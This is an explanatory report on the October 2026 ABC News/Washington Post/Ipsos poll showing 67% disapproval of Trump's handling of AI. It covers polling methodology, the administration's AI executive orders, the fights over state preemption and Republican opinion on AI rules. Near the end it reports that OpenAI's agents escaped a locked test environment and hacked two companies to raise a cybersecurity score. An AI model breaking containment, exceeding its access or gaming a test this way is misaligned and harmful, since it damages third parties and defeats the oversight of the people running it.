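# Public disapproval of Trump's hands-off AI policy in the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll

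## The poll in brief and how to read a presidential approval rating

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed a national sample of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, about three weeks before the US midterm elections. They found that 67% disapproved of the way President Donald Trump was handling artificial intelligence (AI). WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a reprint of the ABC News story on the poll, rounds that share to two-thirds and puts approval at 30%.

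The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments from AI developers to binding federal rules, an approach that critics and much of the press called hands-off. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump had opposed slowing AI development, arguing that this would give China an advantage. In late September he met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

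The 67% measures disapproval of Trump's "handling" of AI, which is broader than his refusal to regulate it. A respondent could disapprove because Trump had done too little to restrain AI companies, because of a nearby data center, or out of a general dislike of the president. The poll's separate question about federal regulation is better evidence of what people think of that policy. The figure is also easy to confuse with one from a different survey, released by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 8 October, which also found 67% disapproval on AI.

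### Who can regulate AI in the United States

Congress has the broadest power. Its constitutional authority over interstate commerce allows it to pass a law that binds every AI developer in the country, with penalties and an agency to enforce it. Such a law needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

A president acting alone can do less, because an executive order is an instruction to the federal government. It can tell agencies what to prioritise and set terms for what the government buys, but it can put duties on private companies only where Congress has already granted the power. President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Orders are also easy to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's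 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

Federal agencies work within statutes that mostly predate modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive claims about a chatbot, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews software that works as a medical device, but neither has a general mandate over AI. Applying an old statute to a new technology has also become riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

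States can pass laws on almost anything that affects their residents' safety and welfare, unless federal law prevents it. A large state can influence products well beyond its borders, because a developer may find it simpler to follow one strict rule everywhere than to run a separate product for each state.

Preemption is the federal government's power to stop states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. It rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state rules explicitly, and courts can also find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. How much room the states keep depends on the statute. States may adopt stricter medical-privacy rules than the federal ones, but where a federal vehicle-safety standard exists, they may not impose a different standard for the same aspect of a car's performance. An executive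 order cannot strike down a state law by itself, although a president can have the Justice Department challenge the law in court.

Someone can want stronger federal rules on AI without wanting preemption, or want preemption without any federal rules. A voluntary accord, by contrast, creates no offence for a company that ignores it, though the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception. Trump's "handling" of AI could include his dealings with Congress, his orders, his stance towards the states and his agreements with executives, and a single approve-or-disapprove question cannot separate them.

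### Approval on one issue and approval overall

Pollsters ask people whether they approve of the way the president is handling the job, which gives the overall approval rating, and whether they approve of the way the president is handling a particular issue, which gives an issue approval rating. The two ratings tend to move together because people who dislike a president usually disapprove of how the president handles most issues.

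The April 2026 poll in the same series shows how close the connection is. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) found that 62% of adults disapproved of Trump's work as president. Disapproval on the eight issues in the poll ranged from 54% for the situation at the Mexican border to 76% for the cost of living. AI was not among the eight, but 67% disapproval would have been unremarkable, since it falls between the figures for Iran (66%) and inflation (72%).

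Issue ratings still add information. In January 2020, during Trump's first term, 44% of adults approved of his work overall, while 56% approved of his handling of the economy. Millions of people who disapproved of him overall evidently gave him credit for the economy. The useful number is therefore the gap between the issue rating and the overall rating in the same poll. An AI rating far worse than the overall rating would suggest that Trump was losing support because of AI. If the two were close, the AI rating might only reflect the public's general opinion of him.

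### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

The AI rating describes all adults, including people who will never vote. The October sample of 2,545 adults included 2,032 registered voters. Election reports often narrow the group further to likely voters, and pollsters do this in different ways. Some drop respondents who seem unlikely to vote. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) instead gave every registered voter a probability of voting and used it to produce the likely-voter results, according to the October topline (the document that lists a poll's questions and overall percentages).

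The choice made little difference to the election question. Democrats led the race for the House of Representatives by eight points among both registered voters (50% to 42%) and likely voters (52% to 44%), according to ABC News' *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026). The choice could matter more for AI if people who don't vote think differently about the technology. They are a large group, as 41% of the weighted sample in the April poll had not voted in the 2024 presidential election or would not say.

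### Panels and weighting

Almost all national pollsters now use panels of people who have agreed to take surveys, instead of calling strangers for each poll. The quality of the results depends heavily on how the pollsters recruited those people.

Ipsos runs a probability-based panel, the KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits by random sampling. Recruitment began with random telephone numbers and moved to postal addresses in 2009 because a growing number of households had only a cellphone, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ipsos KnowledgePanel® and 5K Omnibus Methodology* (2026). Ipsos gives a tablet and an internet connection to members who lack them, and pays every member a reward usually worth about a dollar per survey. People cannot volunteer for the panel, so that chance decides who is invited.

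An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves. YouGov, a large online pollster, mainly uses such panels. It chooses among the volunteers and then adjusts the results to make the sample resemble the country. For a March 2026 survey by the University of Massachusetts Lowell, YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and matched them down to 1,000 (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, *National Survey of American Adults*, 2026). Opt-in polls are cheaper and can be quite accurate, but only if volunteers think like non-volunteers of the same age, education and politics, which no formula can check.

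Both kinds of poll need weighting, which counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Men under 30 made up 7.3% of respondents to the April ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll but 10.1% of the adult population, so each counted as about 1.4 people on average. Weighting reduced the white share of the sample from 64.6% to 59.9%. The pollsters also weighted by education, region, income, language, party and 2024 vote, so a surplus of Democrats in the raw sample is unlikely to explain a bad Trump rating.

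Weighting can't correct for differences within a group. Suppose people who distrust technology are less willing to join an online survey panel. If they have the same age, income and party mix as everyone else, weighting won't fix their underrepresentation, because no census records how many Americans distrust technology.

### A worked example of sampling error

A different random sample of 2,545 adults would have given a slightly different percentage. The margin of sampling error describes how much such results would usually vary. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.98/√*n*, and pollsters normally publish this maximum for the whole survey.

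For 2,545 people, √*n* is about 50.4 and the formula gives 1.9 percentage points, while ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos published 2. The small increase comes from weighting, which counts some respondents more than others and makes the sample only as precise as a somewhat smaller one. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, which Pew Research Center (2026) put at 1.34 for a June survey. The April ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll had a design effect of 1.07. Multiplying 1.9 by the square root of 1.07 gives 2.0, the published October margin.

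Some questions went to a random half of the respondents, which lets pollsters cover more subjects in one interview. Each of these questions had 1,271 to 1,274 answers. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for a sample that size, and the published margin is 2.8. Halving the sample widens the margin by about 40% because the margin depends on the square root of the sample size. One half-sample question, in April, was which party people trusted more on AI. Democrats had 19% and Republicans 18%, a difference well within the margin of error.

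The finding that most adults disapproved still holds, since 67% has a lower bound of about 64% even with the half-sample margin. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. Roughly 760 people in the April sample called themselves Republicans, and a group that size has a margin of nearly 4 points. A change between two polls also includes the sampling error of both, so a 2-point shift between full-sample results could easily be noise.

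A poll's published margin of error is not always a good guide to its quality. The table compares the October survey with four others from 2026: an AI poll that CBS News (2026) ran with YouGov, a July survey by AP-NORC (2026), the UMass Lowell poll, and Angus Reid USA's *Blue Wave?* (2026), a September survey of members of the company's own online forum. The last column gives the size of the simple random sample that would have the published margin.

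| Poll | Adults | 0.98/√*n* (points) | Published margin (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 1.9 | 2 | about 2,400 |
| CBS News, May | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.7 | about 1,300 |
| AP-NORC, July | 1,165 | 2.9 | 3.7 | about 700 |
| Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, March | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.05 | about 590 |
| Angus Reid USA, September | 1,205 | 2.8 | 2.5 | about 1,540 |

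Angus Reid's margin of error can't be right, because it implies a larger sample than the company interviewed. The company gives it "for comparison purposes only", as the margin for a probability sample of that size, but even a perfect probability sample of that size would have a margin of 2.8 points. The Ipsos poll's low design effect also calls for some caution. Ipsos picks each sample from its panel to resemble the population, so less weighting is needed. This makes the estimate more stable, but it doesn't show that panel members think like the people who declined to join.

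### What the margin leaves out

Such refusals are common. AP-NORC reported that 24.9% of the households it approached for its July survey had joined its panel, and that 29.7% of the members it invited completed the interview. Together these give a response rate of 7.4%, or about one in fourteen. In the April ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, two-thirds of the invited panel members answered, but that figure leaves out everyone who had declined to join the panel. A poll with a low response rate can still be accurate, but its result depends on weighting more than a margin of "plus or minus 2 points" suggests.

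The margin also leaves out the effects of question wording, question order, and whether people answer on a screen or to a live interviewer. Whether respondents can choose "not sure" or "no opinion" matters a great deal for a subject as new as AI. In April, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos offered "no opinion" on six senior officials, and between 17% and 34% of adults chose it. The poll did not offer that option on Trump's handling of the eight issues, and only 1% or 2% skipped each item. Part of that gap must exist because Trump is better known than officials such as the chairman of the Federal Reserve, but the gap seems far too wide for that to be the only reason.

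There is a reasonable case for leaving out the "no opinion" option. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Most Americans are critical of Trump on crime, immigration, the economy* (2025) explained that the Washington Post and Ipsos dropped it from their overall approval question in September 2025 because many of the people who had chosen it that April then expressed views of the president in a follow-up question. Those people had used "no opinion" to avoid answering. On AI policy, though, many people may really have no view. If so, a forced choice records guesses, or feelings about Trump in general.

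The two-way share is a rough correction that makes polls with different answer options easier to compare. It is disapproval as a percentage of only those who either approve or disapprove. In April, 40% disapproved of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and 33% approved, so his two-way share was 55%, a clear majority, although the raw figure was below half. The method assumes that people without an opinion would divide like everyone else, which may be false. The correction changes little for Trump on AI in October, when 67% disapproved and 30% approved. Only about 3% of adults gave no answer, and the two-way share is 69%.

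## January 2025 to August 2026: federal AI policy and public opinion move apart

Before Trump returned to office in January 2025, most Americans wanted the government to regulate AI, and most still did in the summer of 2026. Federal policy changed much more than public opinion. For fourteen months the administration removed Biden's rules and tried to stop the states from writing their own. In June 2026 it reversed course slightly, with a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release.

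### January 2025: Trump replaces Biden's order

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's AI order. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan for that goal. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the goal. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

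All of these instructions went to officials. The revocation affected companies because it ended the presidential order under which developers of the largest models reported safety tests. Trump did not replace it with any new duty for companies.

In April 2025, less than three months after Trump's order, 69% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, 15% thought it was, and 16% gave no opinion, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many of the respondents had probably never heard of the order, so the result does not measure opinion of it. It does show that few people thought there were too many federal AI rules when Trump started cutting them back.

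### July 2025: the Senate leaves state AI laws alone

There was little federal law on AI, so most AI law came from the states. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force by the summer of 2025 and nearly 1,000 more were in preparation, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Republican leaders in Congress tried to halt state regulation through Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on 5 June, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and tied it to $500 million of new broadband money. The moratorium was tied to funding because a budget reconciliation bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue.

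Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that two of Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported the moratorium, and that it was the top priority of large companies such as Microsoft and Meta. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the measure's main sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, first negotiated a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain kinds of state law. The deal collapsed, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming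 99-1 Vote*.

The vote created no new law, so the states kept their existing powers. The Senate was less united than the margin makes it look, since Cruz voted with the majority once the compromise had failed. The 17 Republican governors are probably better evidence of how much the party disagreed with the White House.

### The AI Action Plan and the Maryland survey

The White House published the AI Action Plan about three weeks after the vote. The plan listed tasks for federal agencies but gave them no new powers. On the same day, Trump signed an order requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The requirement binds only companies that want to sell to the government.

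The administration also kept a federal body for testing AI models. Biden's administration had set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trump's officials turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Mollenkamp, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*). They also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, supported the plan's goals for innovation and infrastructure but said that it "only minimally addresses the risks of AI".

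A week after the plan came out, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation began a survey of 1,202 adults, reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Unusually, respondents first read a briefing on each proposal and then the strongest arguments for and against it, which experts on both sides had checked. The main proposals dealt with AI programs that make important decisions about people, for instance in healthcare, banking or hiring.

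Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulating these programs convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The arguments for regulation convinced 77% to 84%. In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them, with slightly higher support among Republicans (84%) than Democrats (81%). Similarly, 78% supported letting the government audit programs already in use.

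The respondents had heard the administration's central argument and still favoured the rules, which makes the 79% firmer evidence than an unconsidered answer. But people who have just read a briefing on AI policy no longer resemble the general public. These respondents also came from opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9%. The comparison over time is therefore more useful than the level of support. In March 2024, with Biden's order in force, the same researchers found 81% support for the government test and 77% for the audits, so opinion had hardly changed under a new president with a nearly opposite policy.

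### December 2025: Trump takes on the states

Congress did not pass a ban on state AI laws later in 2025 either, so Trump turned to his own powers. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 different state ones. As an example of a harmful state law it names Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which, it argues, might force AI models to give false answers. Trump's main instructions were these:

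- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to write conditions that would deny the states on it some of the remaining federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.
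- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- Sacks and Kratsios had to draft a recommendation for a law preempting state rules.

Trump's order did not itself invalidate any state law. The task force still had to persuade judges, and the conditions on broadband funding applied only as far as existing law allowed. Lofgren considered the whole approach unconstitutional. In January 2026, Kratsios reassured lawmakers that the order had an exception for state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI. But the exception only limits what the advisers could recommend to Congress. It does not apply to the task force or the funding conditions.

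In a poll that began the day after the signing, Fox News asked registered voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. Of those voters, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while another 11% thought nobody should regulate AI (Fox News, 2026). Respondents could pick only one answer, so a voter who trusted both Congress and Trump had to leave one out. Even so, 44% of voters in the poll approved of Trump's work as president, about four times the share who trusted him most to regulate AI.

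The Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation that promotes marriage and family life, had polled with YouGov on federal preemption of state AI laws, including in November 2025. Its *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* described the results as repeated "bipartisan opposition" to blocking the states. The institute argues for tighter control of technology to protect children, so it had an interest in finding such opposition. But 17 Republican governors also opposed preemption, which suggests that the results were not simply an effect of the questions.

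### March 2026: a framework for Congress

The recommendation that Trump had ordered came out on 20 March 2026. It covers seven areas, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Its best-known proposal is that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The recommendation has no legal force. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the document doesn't even contain instructions for federal agencies.

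The framework did include some proposed federal rules. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) lists age checks, parental controls and limits on collecting data from minors. If Congress enacted them, companies would have real duties concerning children's use of AI products, but these proposals don't address whether a powerful new model is safe to release.

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by random-dial telephone from 19 to 23 March, as the framework came out, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI had risen 5 points since April 2025, to 74%, while only 13% thought it was doing enough. If the April 2025 sample was about as large, that rise is a little more than sampling error would usually produce. Among Democrats, 88% thought the government was not doing enough, compared with 80%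 of independents and 59% of Republicans. Only 23% of Republicans were satisfied with what the government was doing.

### April to June 2026: the vetting order

The administration's position started to shift in April, after Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Reports followed that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. Such a review would have gone well beyond anything in Biden's order.

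Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had taken calls from Sacks, who had left the White House, and from other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump said he worried that the policy could make America lose its technological edge, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

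Trump signed a narrower version of the May draft, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It allows the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from up to 90 in the draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Some people involved had wanted a mandatory review, but Sacks secured the shorter period and voluntary terms, a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

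*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following scheme. The government develops a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

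The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, not from its public release as press accounts usually describe, so the government may see a model some time before the public does. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Most importantly, the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer who ignores the scheme breaks no rule.

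The order set stricter requirements for the government itself. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their cyber defences and required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Joining the clearinghouse was voluntary for companies. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

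The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans on 7 May, when a mandatory review still seemed possible. Among voters, 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it. Support was 90% among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 79% among those who voted for Kamala Harris.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, commissioned the other poll from the research company Morning Consult, which interviewed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* explains that the group had urged the White House that same week to make testing mandatory. Many of the questions lean towards the group's position. One mentions terrorists and hostile governments, and others describe Trump as considering testing or having called for safeguards.

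Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) included a more neutral question, which also separated voluntary from mandatory testing. In response, 71% of Republican voters wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The earlier questions may have inflated the 71%, and this question had no "not sure" option. Three weeks later, Trump signed an order that offers government testing to companies that want it. The order doesn't match any of the three answers exactly, but it is much closer to the voluntary option than to the mandatory testing that most of these voters chose.

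Many Americans were also uneasy about AI in general when Trump signed. In the Economist/YouGov poll that ended the day before, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly and 22% said the pace was about right, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*.

### How well the label "hands-off" fits

Journalists called federal AI policy "hands-off" for most of this period. In June, Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (2026) still applied the label to much of Trump's second term, but described the vetting order as a slight shift. Whether the label is fair depends on whom the government was supposed to leave alone.

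The term "hands-off" fits the policy toward developers of advanced AI models well. Between January 2025 and August 2026 the administration did not require them to get a licence, test a model, report the results or wait before a release. It ended the one reporting duty that Biden had created, and in the June order it barred the new scheme from becoming a licensing system. Kratsios explained the reasoning to lawmakers in January 2026, saying that misuse of the technology called for accountability rather than "blanket restrictions".

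The administration did not leave the industry entirely alone, since it tested models with the developers' consent. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine new models for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, an arrangement that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to a news story that techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reposted. But the White House had proposed cutting $325 million from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, in the 2026 budget. Congressional negotiators left the cut out of their compromise bill.

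Trump also signed at least one binding law that covers AI, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act regulates a harmful use of AI but places no duty on companies for building models.

The government actively promoted the AI industry despite its hands-off approach to regulating it. It launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research, which Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) lists among the year's main AI measures. It also intervened heavily against state regulation, using a litigation task force and conditions on federal money. Officials told Republican legislators in Utah that the White House categorically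 opposed their AI safety bill, which would have required more transparency from companies.

"Hands-off" is a reasonable short name for the administration's refusal to put binding duties on AI developers, but it is misleading as a description of the whole policy. A voter who objected to Washington overriding the laws of Utah or Florida would be complaining about too much federal action, but would give the same "disapprove" answer as someone who wanted more of it.

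### What Republican voters wanted

Politico's *Poll*, a spring 2026 story that mentions the Utah dispute, reports on a survey that examined Trump's voters in more detail than most. Only 13% of them wanted Washington to leave AI to the market without regulation. About three in four wanted the government to act, but that figure combines support for strict rules with support for broad principles that companies would work out, so it doesn't show how many wanted strict regulation. Setting broad principles could be close to Trump's own policy.

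In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, randomly sampled from a voter file and interviewed on 15–18 May, 78% said it was urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public, even if it slows innovation, and 19% chose promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public. Republicans were only slightly below Democrats (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The second option is unattractive, and some defenders of light regulation would say that innovation protects the public. However, Fox News conducts its polls with a Democratic and a Republican firm and has no obvious reason to want this result.

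The AI Policy Institute, which advocates for AI safety rules, got similar answers from 1,007 likely voters in a poll it released in June. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 72% in each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. Support was higher for a guaranteed "off" switch, at 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | View | Republicans | Democrats |
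|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | AI that makes important decisions should pass a government test before use | 84% | 81% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | 1,397 adults | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 59% | 88% |
| Institute for Family Studies | May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | Supports the White House proposal to vet AI systems | 90% (Trump voters) | 79% (Harris voters) |
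| Americans for Responsible Innovation | May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | The law should require security tests of the most advanced AI | 71% | not surveyed |
| Balara, for Fox News | May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 77% | 83% |
| AI Policy Institute, in Cawley | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety tests before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% |

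Advocacy groups sponsored two of the six polls, and a third came from an institute with a clear position on the issue. The Maryland and Fox News polls had no such sponsor and found Republican support at least as high as the two advocacy groups' polls did. Without those two polls, it would be reasonable to discount the results from the advocacy groups and the institute.

The Quinnipiac figure looks out of place, with Republicans 29 points below Democrats, but it comes from the only question in the table about how the government is performing. In March 2026 "the government" meant a Republican president and a Republican Congress, so a Republican who answered "not enough" was criticising their own side. The institute's question presented vetting as a White House idea, and Trump voters were 11 points more favourable than Harris voters. When the institute asked about safety evaluations without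 mentioning the White House, the two groups gave practically the same answers, which suggests that Republicans and Democrats want about the same thing if a question leaves out who is in charge.

Trump voters were less united when a question set AI safety against competition with China. Politico asked them to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then develops it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who didn't consider themselves part of his MAGA movement, 54% preferred safety. MAGA voters split 42% to 42%. Their support for safety was far below the 90% who supported vetting when the question mentioned no tradeoff. The gap partly reflects different wording and different groups, but it suggests that the 90% includes many people whose support would weaken in a real argument about China.

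Trump's voters were closer to the White House on who should regulate AI than the fight over state laws might suggest. In the Politico poll, 59% of them wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24% wanted the states to. This is compatible with the opposition to preemption that the Institute for Family Studies reported, because someone can prefer a single national standard and still object to losing their state's rules before a national one replaces them. Blackburn made the same argument in the Senate.

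### Why they could want rules and still back Trump

The simplest explanation is that AI was not important enough to Republicans to change their view of Trump. In an AP-NORC poll in May 2026, about six in ten Republicans approved of his handling of the economy, down from about eight in ten in February, yet they still largely supported him, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Because discontent over the economy had not turned most of them against him, a disagreement about testing AI models was unlikely to do so.

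Many Republicans who wanted AI rules may also not have thought they disagreed with Trump. He told Fox News that there should be some safeguards on advanced AI, and 89% of the Republicans in the Morning Consult poll agreed. In the same poll, 71% said their views were closer to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe", while 12% chose Sacks's line about letting the private sector "cook". A Republican who wanted rules could side with Bessent, blame Sacks, and still support Trump, who had employed them both. The poll also showed that 82% agreed Big Tech companies should not be allowed to police themselves. Four months later, Trump announced his self-policing accord with AI executives.

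In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters which party would handle AI better. Voters were almost evenly divided, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, but 84% of Republicans chose their own party. Wanting stricter rules evidently did not lead most Republicans to think that Democrats should write them.

AI regulation also conflicts less with conservative principles than the word "regulation" implies. Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland programme, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary" of unconstrained AI. In the Morning Consult poll, 83% of Republican voters were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI, and a party that favours a strong defence can easily treat model testing as a security measure. Other Republican voters worry more about their children or their jobs.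 Politico found that 51% of non-MAGA Trump voters and 42% of MAGA voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

Few Trump voters chose to leave AI to the market when Politico offered that option in neutral words. Their support for rules therefore can't be explained entirely by people's readiness to agree with questions that mention "safety", though the close split among MAGA voters over China suggests that wording explains some of it. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's Action Plan, read the results as showing that Republican voters were not convinced by the case for no regulation but didn't want to shut the technology down either.

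### Trump's rating on AI before the autumn

Few pollsters asked about Trump's handling of AI itself in this period. One of the first was YouGov, which surveyed 2,226 adult citizens from 16 to 22 January 2026, a year after Trump had replaced Biden's order. About 26% approved of his handling of AI, 42% disapproved and 31% were not sure, according to YouGov's *Trump Issue Handling* (2026). Far fewer were unsure about his handling of most other issues in the survey, such as taxes (13%) and Ukraine (18%).

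In polls by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which are separate from the Lowell survey, the share of respondents who said Trump had handled AI poorly rose from 50% in March 2026 to 57% in late summer. In the later poll, 23% said he had handled it well, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), which reports both late-summer figures. That release appears to draw on the same 1,000 interviews, from 21 to 26 August, as UMass Poll's *Over Two-thirds of Americans Disapprove of President Trump’s Handling of Iran War* (2026), which put his overall approval at 32% and disapproval at 64%.

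Trump's overall approval had fallen only one point since March, while his negative rating on AI had risen seven points, so a general decline in his popularity doesn't explain much of the change on AI. Among people with an opinion, 71% rated him negatively on AI and 67% on his presidency as a whole. The difference is small and the two questions were worded differently, but it gives no sign that AI was one of his stronger issues. His negative rating on AI rose despite the vetting order, which was signed between the two surveys.

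## September 2026: AI company leaders ask for a slowdown and Trump refuses

Trump's ratings on AI were already poor in the summer of 2026, when the people building the most advanced models began asking the government to help them slow down. In mid-September Trump called their warnings a hoax. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with some of the same people. Ten days after that, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos began interviewing people for their poll.

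### July: the OpenAI break-in and the open letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. They hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for what it could do.

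A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but they did not yet ask for one to begin. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". The signatories worried that companies might soon automate AI research, with AI systems helping to build better ones, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control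 the results.

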